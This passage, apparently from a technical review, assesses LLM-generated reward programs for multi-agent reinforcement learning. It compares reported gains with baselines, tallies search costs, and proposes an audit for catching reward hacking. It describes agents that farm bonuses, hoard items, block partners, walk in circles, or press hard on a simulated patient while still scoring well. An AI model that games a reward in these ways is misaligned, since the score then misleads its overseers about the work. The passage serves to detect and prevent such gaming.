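A second foraging study had a much weaker baseline and a much larger gain. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* trained QMIX with five seeds on an eight-by-eight map with three agents and two food items. An episode counted as a success if the team collected at least one item. With the task reward alone, teams succeeded in 0.1% of episodes. When a language model chose the weights of five hand-written features, they succeeded in about 95%, whether the weights stayed fixed for long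 phases, changed gradually or changed before every episode.

The paper acknowledges that hand-set weights, which were not tested, would plausibly have done as well. The results with VDN, a simpler learner than QMIX, are another reason for caution. VDN succeeded in 49.6% of episodes without any shaping, although the results varied greatly between seeds. Switching from QMIX to VDN therefore removed about half of the problem that the reward was supposed to solve.

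In the same study, shaping added little where the baseline was already strong. In a battle of three marines against three, QMIX won 98.8% of the time without shaping and 99.9% with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In Spread, the landmark-covering task, the baseline succeeded in 74.4% of episodes. Weights that changed gradually raised this to 86.7%, but weights that could change before every episode lowered it to 15.2%.

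The replay buffer helps explain that collapse, because its 5,000 episodes had rewards calculated with many different weights. The tasks differed in many ways besides the strength of their baselines, so three tasks aren't enough to establish a general rule about when shaping helps.

### One program in new kitchens and battles

GARDEN has the strongest evidence that a generated reward can beat native shaping. Urgun froze one program for Overcooked and one for SMAX, then trained new teams in held-out scenarios, with ten seeds for each reward. The ± figures are standard errors across those training runs:

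| Held-out scenario | Native shaping | GARDEN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 100 ± 3.4 | 158.2 ± 6.8 | 58.2% |
| Counter Circuit | 100 ± 4.3 | 152.5 ± 15.8 | 52.5% |
| Ten marines against eleven | 27.3% ± 0.96 | 96.1% ± 0.90 | 68.8 points |
| Ten randomised units against ten | 74.6% ± 1.80 | 83.6% ± 0.86 | 9.0 points |

The kitchen scores are percentages of the average return with native shaping, and the battle scores are win rates. Urgun doesn't give the kitchens' original returns, so we can't tell how many extra soups a gain of 58.2% represents.

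Variation between training runs can't plausibly explain these results. The gain in Forced Coordination is more than seven times its standard error, and the gain in Counter Circuit is about three times. But the Counter Circuit runs varied much more than those with native shaping. Their standard error of 15.8 with ten seeds implies a standard deviation of about 50, compared with about 14 for native shaping. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about one run in seven would score below the native average.

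The largest gain came in a battle where native shaping left plenty of room for improvement. Rutherford and colleagues note that this battle is much harder in SMAX than in the older benchmark. Urgun had also looked at one of the two held-out battles in pilot experiments, so it wasn't entirely new to the study's designer, although the language model had no access to it.

Of the two more limited searches in SMAX, the one with fixed training reports produced a program that won 91.2% of the marine battles and 77.1% of the randomised ones. The Eureka-style search's program won 87.6% and 70.8%. All three generated programs beat native shaping by a wide margin against the larger marine team. In the randomised battles, however, the Eureka-style program's win rate was 3.8 percentage points below that of native shaping, which shows that a program can pass its development tests and still reduce the win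 rate in a new scenario.

The Overcooked gains are measured against a baseline whose native shaping reward stays constant. Carroll and colleagues instead reduced their shaping reward to zero over the first 2.5 million steps in most kitchens and 3.5 million in Coordination Ring. On that schedule, a team in Forced Coordination would spend about half of GARDEN's five million steps learning from the task reward alone. Urgun doesn't test that schedule, which might have improved the baseline or left it with too little guidance in a kitchen that needs a lot.

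### Truck platoons and robot swarms

In the truck study, the comparison reward was already dense and specific to the task. Trucks that drive close together in a line, called a platoon, use less fuel. In *An Automated Reinforcement Learning Reward Design Framework with Large Language Model*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 trucks on a network of 41 cities in eastern China. The trucks could form platoons by waiting at hubs, changing speed or both. In three scenarios the goal was to maximise the profit from platooning, and in the other three it was to travel in platoons while avoiding delays.

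PCRD, their search system, used GPT-4o to write the rewards and QMIX to train the trucks. The comparison rewards came from earlier work by researchers in the field, and a version of Eureka adapted to the task searched for the same number of rounds. Each score is the best value the method reached:

| Goal and method of coordination | Hand-written | Eureka | PCRD | PCRD's gain over hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
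| Profit, waiting | 15,324 | 14,451 | 17,314 | 13.0% |
| Profit, speed | 11,018 | 10,594 | 10,656 | −3.3% |
| Profit, both | 11,115 | 10,009 | 11,904 | 7.1% |
| Platooning and delay, waiting | 0.610 | 0.715 | 0.716 | 17.4% |
| Platooning and delay, speed | 0.380 | 0.384 | 0.435 | 14.6% |
| Platooning and delay, both | 0.399 | 0.437 | 0.483 | 21.0% |

The gains in the last column average 11.6%. Wei and colleagues report about 10%, but most of their percentages divide the difference by PCRD's score instead of the hand-written reward's, which makes the gains look slightly smaller.

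Generated rewards were most useful when the task combined two goals. Both PCRD and Eureka beat the hand-written reward in all three scenarios that counted delays as well as profit. With profit as the only goal, Eureka lost all three comparisons and PCRD lost one. One possible explanation is that people find it hard to balance competing goals. But the search could also test 20 rewards and keep the best, so the results don't show that the language model was better at balancing them. Wei and colleagues trained with each reward five times, but the table gives the best scores, which are higher than a typical run would produce.

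Zhu and colleagues had 30 robots fill the shapes of letters. Their method, LAMARL, has the language model write a simple starting policy as well as the reward. The policy pulls each robot towards the shape, pushes it away from its neighbours and matches its speed to theirs. During training, a penalty keeps the learned actions close to those of this policy.

Across 26 letters, LAMARL's robots covered 58.4% of the target shape on average, compared with 56.3% for robots trained on a hand-written reward. But those robots had no starting policy, so the difference of about two percentage points can't be attributed to the reward alone and may be due entirely to the policy. A hand-designed controller, which needed no training, covered 58.2%.

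In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues separate the two effects by keeping the generated reward and removing the starting policy. For the letter R, training then took 1,360 episodes to converge instead of 720, and the robots were spread less evenly, with an unevenness score of 0.15 compared with 0.11. Robots trained on the hand-written reward scored 0.13 for the same letter in the main comparison. The two experiments may not have measured unevenness in exactly the same way, but they provide no evidence that the generated reward was better than the hand-written one.

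Without the starting policy, the robots still collided and spread out badly on the L and T shapes after 4,000 episodes. One likely reason is that the generated reward was 1 if a robot met all three conditions and 0 otherwise, so robots got no reward for partial progress. Zhu and colleagues consider the reward too simple for some shapes.

The reported 185.9% improvement in sample efficiency is the ratio of training time without the starting policy to training time with it, such as $1360/720=189\%$ for R. Training was therefore about 1.9 times as fast, not almost three times as fast, as a 185.9% improvement would suggest. This gain came from the starting policy, not the reward.

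### Faster learning and the whole bill

Sample efficiency measures how much experience one team needs to reach a given level of performance once the reward program has been found. It doesn't count the teams trained during the search for that program, so a program can improve sample efficiency and still increase the total training the project requires.

In Urgun and Gungor's Cramped Room experiments, the team trained with the second-generation program reached the baseline's final level in nearly half of the 21 training iterations, saving about 10. The search had trained eight candidates for 21 iterations each, 168 in total. Training about 17 more teams to the baseline's level with this program would save as many iterations as the search used. In Forced Coordination, the baseline team's final return was only 32, so reaching that level sooner mattered little.

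On LLM-ALSO's shorter schedule, the diagnostic run, six pilot teams and 14 test branches add up to

$$2.05+6\times0.85+14\times0.3=11.35\text{ million steps}.$$

The search takes about 5.5 times as many steps as an ordinary run, which takes 2.05 million. The chosen team then has to finish training. Continuing from the winning branches adds about 0.65 million steps, bringing the total to 12 million.

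The largest gain with MAPPO came from a longer schedule, with a diagnostic run of 10 million steps and branches of 0.5 million. That search takes $10+5.1+7=22.1$ million steps, and finishing the team's training brings the total to about 30 million, three times as many as an ordinary 10-million-step run. The extra steps may be justified because they raised the peak return from 0.75 to 0.98. On the four smaller maps, MAPPO already reached 1.00 without help, and using six times as many steps only made learning somewhat faster.

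GARDEN needs three runs with native shaping. Each of its six candidates then takes three formal tests and up to two trial runs, so the most a search can use is

$$3+6\times(3+2)=33\text{ runs}.$$

Each run takes 4,997,120 steps, so the limit is about 165 million steps each for Overcooked and SMAX. The total can be lower because the model may skip its trials, and a trial that exactly matches a formal test counts as that test. Without trials, a search still needs 21 runs, or about 105 million steps.

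| Search | Training needed for the search | One ordinary run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate search for each Overcooked kitchen | 168 iterations | 21 iterations | 8 |
| LLM-ALSO, shorter schedule | 11.35 million steps | 2.05 million steps | 5.5 |
| LLM-ALSO, longer schedule | 22.1 million steps | 10 million steps | 2.2 |
| PCRD, for each truck scenario | 20 to 24 runs | 1 run | 20 to 24 |
| GARDEN, for each family of scenarios | 21 to 33 runs | 1 run | 21 to 33 |

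PCRD has a range because it may train the previous round's winner again, as the published algorithm implies. LAMARL isn't in the table because it doesn't train a team to test each reward. Almost all its training goes into the final team.

A search that requires many training runs can still be practical if the simulator is fast. Rutherford and colleagues measured about one minute for an Overcooked run and ten minutes for a battle run. At those speeds, 33 runs would take about half an hour in Overcooked and five and a half hours in the battle task. GARDEN used different networks and hardware, so its actual times may differ. If each run took a day, the same search would take more than a month on one machine.

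Using language models adds a separate cost. GARDEN's SMAX search used 15.0 million input tokens, compared with 3.5 million for the search with fixed reports and 3.3 million for the Eureka-style search. These figures exclude the time people spent setting up the simulator, prompts and search rules.

### How reuse spreads the cost

A reward program that works for new teams turns the search into a one-time expense. If the search costs as much as $S$ ordinary runs and somebody uses the program to train $k$ teams, the average cost per team is

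$$1+\frac{S}{k}\text{ runs}.$$

At GARDEN's limit of 33 runs, the cost per team depends heavily on how often people use the program:

| Teams trained with the program | Average cost per team, in ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34 |
| 10 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 1.33 |
| 330 | 1.1 |

Urgun trained 20 teams per family in the held-out scenarios, so each team effectively required up to 2.65 runs. Someone who needs one team in one kitchen would have little reason to run the search, but a laboratory that trains hundreds of teams in different kitchens would barely notice the extra runs.

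A broad search can also take less computation than several narrow ones, because its program can be reused. A search like Urgun and Gungor's takes eight runs and must be repeated for each kitchen, so five kitchens take 40 runs. GARDEN's search takes at most 33, however many kitchens use the resulting program. The broad search therefore takes less computation once there are five kitchens, if the runs are about equally long and one program works well in all of them. Nobody has compared the quality of the two kinds of program in the same kitchen, and a program written for a single layout might be better there.

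The program also has to be checked before it is reused. Training three teams with native shaping and three with the generated reward would add only six runs for each new scenario. This check could catch failures like the Eureka-style program's loss in the randomised battles, though detecting a loss of less than four percentage points might take more than three teams per reward.

The compute used by LLM-ALSO's search is harder to spread across teams. LLM-ALSO changes its shaping in response to one team's progress, and the final result includes policies from the winning branches. A new team would learn at a different pace, so the old schedule might not suit it. Wu and colleagues don't test whether a finished schedule works for new teams, so for now the search compute has to be counted again for every team.

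### A baseline with the same budget

Most of these studies train the final teams for the same number of steps. This makes the learning curves comparable, but the generated reward also benefits from a search that the baseline didn't have. An equal-budget comparison would give the baseline the same total amount of training, including the steps taken by the search, used as effectively as possible.

For someone who needs only one team, the extra training could go into a single longer run or into several ordinary runs, from which they keep the best team. LLM-ALSO's total on the longer schedule, about 30 million steps, would pay for three MAPPO runs with the task reward. Their peak returns averaged 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the best of three would be expected to reach about

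$$0.75+0.85\times0.12\approx0.85.$$

That is well below LLM-ALSO's 0.98, so keeping the best of several runs probably doesn't explain the gain. A single run of 30 million steps might do better than three short ones, but Wu and colleagues don't report one. A longer run would be especially informative for QMIX on the largest map, where it made little progress in 2.05 million steps with either the task reward or LLM-ALSO.

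For someone who wants a reusable reward, the baseline should also search for a better reward, but without a language model, rather than just train longer with the same native shaping. In Overcooked, one could try the native shaping at five strengths, each both constant and fading to zero. Running these ten versions in three development kitchens would take 30 runs, slightly fewer than GARDEN's limit. The same selection rule would choose the best version, and ten new teams would test it in each held-out kitchen.

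If GARDEN still led by 50%, the gain would have to come from something that adjusting the existing rewards can't provide, such as new kinds of bonuses. If the difference almost disappeared, most of the benefit would have come from testing many versions. The two SMAX searches with matched numbers of candidates and trials come closest to this standard, but both also use a language model.

Compute can also go toward tuning the learner's settings. Rutherford and colleagues scored higher on Overcooked with tuned settings than with those from the original paper. Carroll and colleagues used different learning rates and shaping schedules for different kitchens. Holding the settings fixed, as Urgun does, isolates the effect of the reward, but the fixed settings may suit one reward better than the other. Giving each reward a small, equal amount of tuning would reduce that risk.

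Hand-written rewards also took work to develop. The people who wrote the truck rewards presumably tried several versions, but nobody counts those trials when comparing their result with PCRD's 20 candidates. Native shaping in Overcooked has been available for years, so many projects have reused the original work. For a new task with no existing reward, a fair comparison would give a person and a language model the same number of training runs and record the working hours. None of the team studies has made this comparison.

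## Detecting a reward program that has distorted the goal

In GARDEN's battle of five marines against six, the win rate showed that the first draft of the reward program had failed, but did not show why. Urgun's language model examined records of the fighting, found missed chances to fire, and revised the program, which raised the number of wins from 22 to 238 out of 256 episodes.

The first draft's penalties for individual deaths, which the revision removed, could plausibly have caused the problem. Suppose the reward for winning is 1, the penalty for dying is $c$, and joining an attack raises a marine's chance of dying by 0.4. Attacking then adds an expected penalty of $0.4c$. In a skilled team, one more attacker might raise the chance of winning by 0.4, so the penalty discourages attacking only if $c$ is above 1. In a new team that loses almost every battle, one more attacker might raise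 that chance by only 0.01, so any $c$ above 0.025 discourages attacking.

The revision also changed at least three other terms, so confirming this explanation could take 16 training runs, one for each combination of the four changes. Luck is a less likely cause, although Urgun trained each draft with only one seed. In the two held-out battles, win rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2 to 6 percentage points. A poor draft's win rate might vary more, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 84 points.

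This draft was easy to reject because its team lost. A distorted program is harder to notice when the team still does its job.

### Failures specific to teams

Urgun and Gungor warn of agents that hoard resources or jam corridors in pursuit of their own rewards. Two other failures are an agent that collects bonuses over and over, and a pair of agents whose habits work only with each other. Each leaves a trace in the logs, but harmless behaviour can leave a similar one:

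| Failure | Trace in the logs | Harmless explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | An agent picks up many more items than it uses, or holds them for a long time | It is stocking up while the pots are full |
| Blocking | A partner keeps trying to move and stays on the same tile | The kitchen is so tight that cooks collide under any reward |
| Farming bonuses | One agent's shaping reward rises without more deliveries, and its actions undo each other | It is correcting a mistake, such as putting back the wrong item |
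| Private convention | The task return falls sharply with a partner from another training run | The new partner is simply worse at the task |

Team totals can hide all of these, so the logs need separate counts for each agent, and the same counts for teams trained without the program. Twenty blocked moves per episode are little evidence of distortion if teams trained with native shaping have just as many.

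### What selecting by task return can't prevent

The evidence supports Urgun and Gungor's claim that choosing programs by task return alone reduces the risk of reward hacking, but not their stronger claim, in the same paper, that this prevents reward hacking. The rule rejects a program if its team gets a lower task return than another candidate's team. The chosen program may still have a loophole if its team delivers more soups than the others. The rule also misses any harm that the task reward doesn't measure.

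Urgun and Gungor's results include a mild example. They also counted invalid deliveries, which add nothing to the return. In Cramped Room, the best second-generation team delivered 9.40 soups per episode, compared with 9.00 for the best first-generation team, but it also made more invalid deliveries (0.75, compared with 0.25). The extra soups were worth 8 points, so the first-generation program would have been the better choice if each invalid delivery wasted more than 16 points' worth of ingredients. The difference is small and could be chance, and invalid deliveries fell between the two generations in the other three kitchens. In Coordination Ring, they fell from 11.30 for the baseline to 0.85. But the selection rule doesn't consider invalid deliveries, so it would have made the same choices if they had risen in every kitchen.

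Agents can also improve with little change in returns. Mao and Perrault trained seven agents to harvest apples from six patches, where a patch never recovers once it loses its last apple. Training helped many more patches survive, but the team's reward stayed nearly flat.

The clearest cases of bad behaviour earning a high score come from single robots. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people rated 257 clips of trained policies on how fully the robot completed its task and how natural its behaviour looked. Of the 67 policies in the clips for a humanoid robot that had to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the hand-written reward supplied with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural. Two scripted policies earned about as much, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place, so the reference reward itself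 was flawed.

In another task, a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kN at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kg. Most of the search methods in the study ranked candidates on these tasks by the reference reward. This selection can't remove behaviour that the reference reward doesn't penalise.

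Both raters were among the paper's authors. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. They agreed less about naturalness (rank correlation 0.54) than about completion (0.83). A strange gait may also be harmless. The force on the patient's arm is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. The team studies don't report ratings of this kind, so how often their best teams behave badly is unknown.

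### Known faults in generated reward code

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked for recurring faults in reward programs that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for single agents in small grid worlds. One common fault was reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. In a task where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

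The other common fault was misreading the environment, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. This was easier to prevent, since all the programs passed automatic checks for such errors when the prompt described every action and data field.

To detect reward hacking, Wang and colleagues flag a program if the agent's average reward, including shaping, is above 0.5 while its success rate is below 20%. If a program gives 0.02 for each step forward, the agent reaches the first threshold after 25 steps, whether it is circling or heading for the key. The rule can therefore flag a program that is starting to work. In a corridor task tested with only three seeds, the average success rate was 71% with this rule and 100% without it, apparently because false alarms led the language model to rewrite useful programs. The best threshold also differed between tasks, so a flag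 is a good reason to examine some episodes but not enough to reject a program.

Describing common faults in the prompt may prevent some of them. In the corridor task, the success rate after revision was 11.5% when the model received only the training results, and 70.7% when the prompt also described common faults. With a diagnosis of the current program added, the rate was 86.7%, but this further increase could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison, where the model had the same advice from the start, none of six tests showed a reliable benefit from revising the program after a trial run.

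### Rewards that fit one learner or one scenario

Overfitting was already a problem when people designed rewards by hand. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that the researchers behind eight publications on driving had all adjusted their rewards by trial and error until the trained policy was satisfactory. Its authors knew of no research on the consequences.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that people can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that the reward works less well with others. A search with a language model carries the same risk, since it tests many rewards with one learner and keeps the best.

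More recent results with teams are similar. On a 10-by-10 foraging map, fixed shaping from LLM-ALSO's six components lowered QMIX's peak return from 0.85 to 0.76 but raised MAPPO's average return from 0.84 to 0.91. This is only weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues may have used different weights for the two learners and QMIX's results varied between seeds. A reward can also overfit the scenarios used to design it, as the Eureka-style program did when it performed worse than native shaping in one unseen battle.

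A reward may suit only one stage of training. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained robot policy and briefly trained each copy with a different reward. While the policy was weak, the rankings of the rewards were unstable or favoured a reward with plenty of early guidance. Later in training, a reward closer to the real task gave better results.

They then compared several training schedules for a robot arm opening a cabinet, with eight seeds each:

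| Schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Early guidance, then a switch after a short warm-up | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| The same switch after a warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The short warm-up worked best here, but no schedule was best for every set of rewards tested. Even with the short warm-up, success had fallen to less than half its peak by the end of training. An audit should therefore test the final policy, or whichever saved policy people intend to use, instead of reporting the best result during training.

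### An audit in six steps

The following audit starts with existing logs and ends with the program's code. None of the team studies has tested the whole sequence, so its rejection rules are practical suggestions, not established thresholds.

| Step | Result that should lead to rejection or revision |
|---|---|
| 1. Plot shaping reward against task return | Shaping reward keeps rising in the second half of training while task return stays flat or falls |
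| 2. Remove one term at a time | The team does as well without a term (remove it), or as well on the task reward alone (reject the program) |
| 3. Continue training without shaping | Teams trained without shaping end up clearly better than copies that kept it |
| 4. Swap partners and layouts | New partners cause a larger loss than they do for teams trained with native shaping, or the return in a new layout falls below native shaping |
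| 5. Watch episodes | The agents do something the designers would forbid, whatever their return |
| 6. Have a person read the code | The reader finds a repeatable way to earn more than the task would pay |

For the two-cook program, which has three bonuses, a reasonable audit would take about 44 training runs. Training five teams on the full program and five on each version with one bonus removed takes 20 runs. Training five teams with native shaping and five on the task reward alone adds 10. Continuing ten copies for a fifth of the usual time adds the equivalent of 2, and testing two new layouts with three teams per reward adds 12. The total is a third more than the limit for GARDEN's whole search, but the runs would take less than an hour at the speeds that Rutherford and colleagues measured in Overcooked.

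#### Shaping against task return

The first plot should show the task return and each agent's shaping reward per episode, with the shaping reward multiplied by $\lambda$. It helps to calculate how much shaping reward a team would get from doing the task as intended. The two-cook program gives 15 points per soup, so a team that delivers five soups should get about 75. If it gets 275, about 200 points came from something else.

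Shaping reward normally rises first in early training because it guides agents that can't yet do the task, so the rule uses the second half. A harmful program may not show up in the plot if its rewards are small. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* limits shaping to about 5% of the environment's reward, yet success in the landmark task still collapsed when the weights could change every episode. The plot is also of little use for potential-based shaping, because its rewards largely cancel out over an episode.

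#### Removing terms

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every extra shaping term gives a policy something new to exploit. A term that doesn't help is therefore worth removing even if it has caused no trouble so far.

Small effects are hard to detect. In Forced Coordination, GARDEN's returns had a standard deviation of about 21.5 points between runs, on a scale where native shaping scores 100. With five runs per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of

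$$21.5\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\approx13.6\text{ points}.$$

A term would have to change the return by about 27 points, or 17% of GARDEN's average in that kitchen, to stand out clearly.

Removing one term at a time can also miss terms that duplicate each other. If a program rewards a cook both for approaching the pot and for facing it, removing either term may change nothing, even though the cook needs one of them. Removing one term may also leave a loophole open. Without the bonus for taking onions off the divider, a cook could still earn the bonus for putting them on it every second step, by repeatedly picking up the same onion and putting it back.

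#### Continuing without shaping

For this test, one copy of each finished team continues training with the program and another continues on the task reward alone. Both copies should use the same learning rate. GARDEN's learning rate falls steadily during training, so the copies would need a rate higher than its final value to change much.

A fall in return just after the shaping stops isn't enough to reject the program. Suppose the two-cook team delivers five soups. The second cook's critic has learned to predict about 160 points per episode, but without shaping the cook receives only 100. Until the critic adjusts, even good actions can lead to returns below its predictions, and the policy may get worse for that reason alone. Briefly training only the critic before updating the policy should reduce this effect.

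If the copy without shaping does better, the program may still be useful early in training, before a switch to the task reward. If neither copy improves, the result is weak evidence either way, because the policies may have stopped exploring, and a lazy agent has no incentive to change while its partner earns the shared reward for both.

#### New partners and layouts

Pairing each first cook with each second cook from five Forced Coordination teams gives 25 pairs, of which 5 trained together and 20 didn't. Suppose the original pairs average 100 points and the mixed pairs average 40, a loss of 60%. If teams trained with native shaping lose 55% in the same test, the reward program has made little difference. Under any reward, agents that always train together often develop habits that work only with their usual partners, which is one of the problems Carroll and colleagues designed their Overcooked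 experiments to study.

A team with an idle agent can pass this test easily, because if one cook makes every soup alone, replacing the other changes almost nothing. *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025), which pairs trained agents with people in Overcooked, found that teams with similar task rewards can cooperate to very different degrees. It therefore measures interdependence, which is how much each player's actions depend on what the other does. A simple version for a kitchen is to count the items that one cook puts down and the other then uses.

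Testing on new layouts matters most if people plan to reuse the reward program. A program written for a single kitchen doesn't have to work elsewhere, though a failure in a slightly altered version of that kitchen would still be a warning. If the program might later be used with another learner or other settings, the test should include those too.

#### Watching episodes

Watching a few episodes is enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If agents misbehave in 5% of episodes, watching 20 chosen at random gives a 64% chance of seeing the problem at least once, and watching 59 raises the chance to 95%. Watching a mix of random episodes and ones with unusual logs, such as high shaping reward but few deliveries, is more efficient. The viewer should be someone who didn't design the program and doesn't know which reward each team was trained with.

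Some harm can't be seen on video. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human judgements of task completion closely matched the benchmark scores for simple manipulation tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.78. For robots assisting patients, the correlation was only 0.36, partly because viewers often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient. Forces, collisions and wasted items therefore need to be measured separately.

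A language model can watch far more episodes than a person, but it may be least reliable on the policies that look best. Claude Opus 5's ratings of high-scoring clips differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human raters' differed by about 0.23. The benchmark score is imperfect, so this comparison doesn't show that the people were always right.

#### Reading the code

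Once the reader knows what the agents do, they can look for the lines of the program that encourage it. For each reward, the reader should check whether an agent can earn it twice for the same progress, whether another action can undo that progress, and whether the right agent receives it. The reader also needs the weight $\lambda$, the discount factor and the rules for ending an episode, because these affect which behaviour earns the most reward. Papers often omit such details. Of the ten driving papers that *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step.

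Safeguards in a reward program deserve as much scrutiny as bonuses. In *NestRL* (2026), the reward for an Overcooked task gives all agents 0.5 points when one of them interacts with an object, but nothing for repeated interactions with the same object. This stops an agent from earning points by repeatedly picking up the same onion. But if the code counts every new onion as a new object, the agent could still earn points by fetching onions that nobody needs. To rule this out, the reader would have to check how the code identifies objects.

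People reading a reward program can miss faults that depend on how two agents learn together, and they may approve code without checking it closely. A reviewer can also write down the highest-reward sequence of actions that avoids finishing the task, then run the program on it. If that sequence scores higher than completing the task, the program needs to change, even if no trained team has found the loophole yet. After any change, the training tests have to be repeated with teams trained on the new program.
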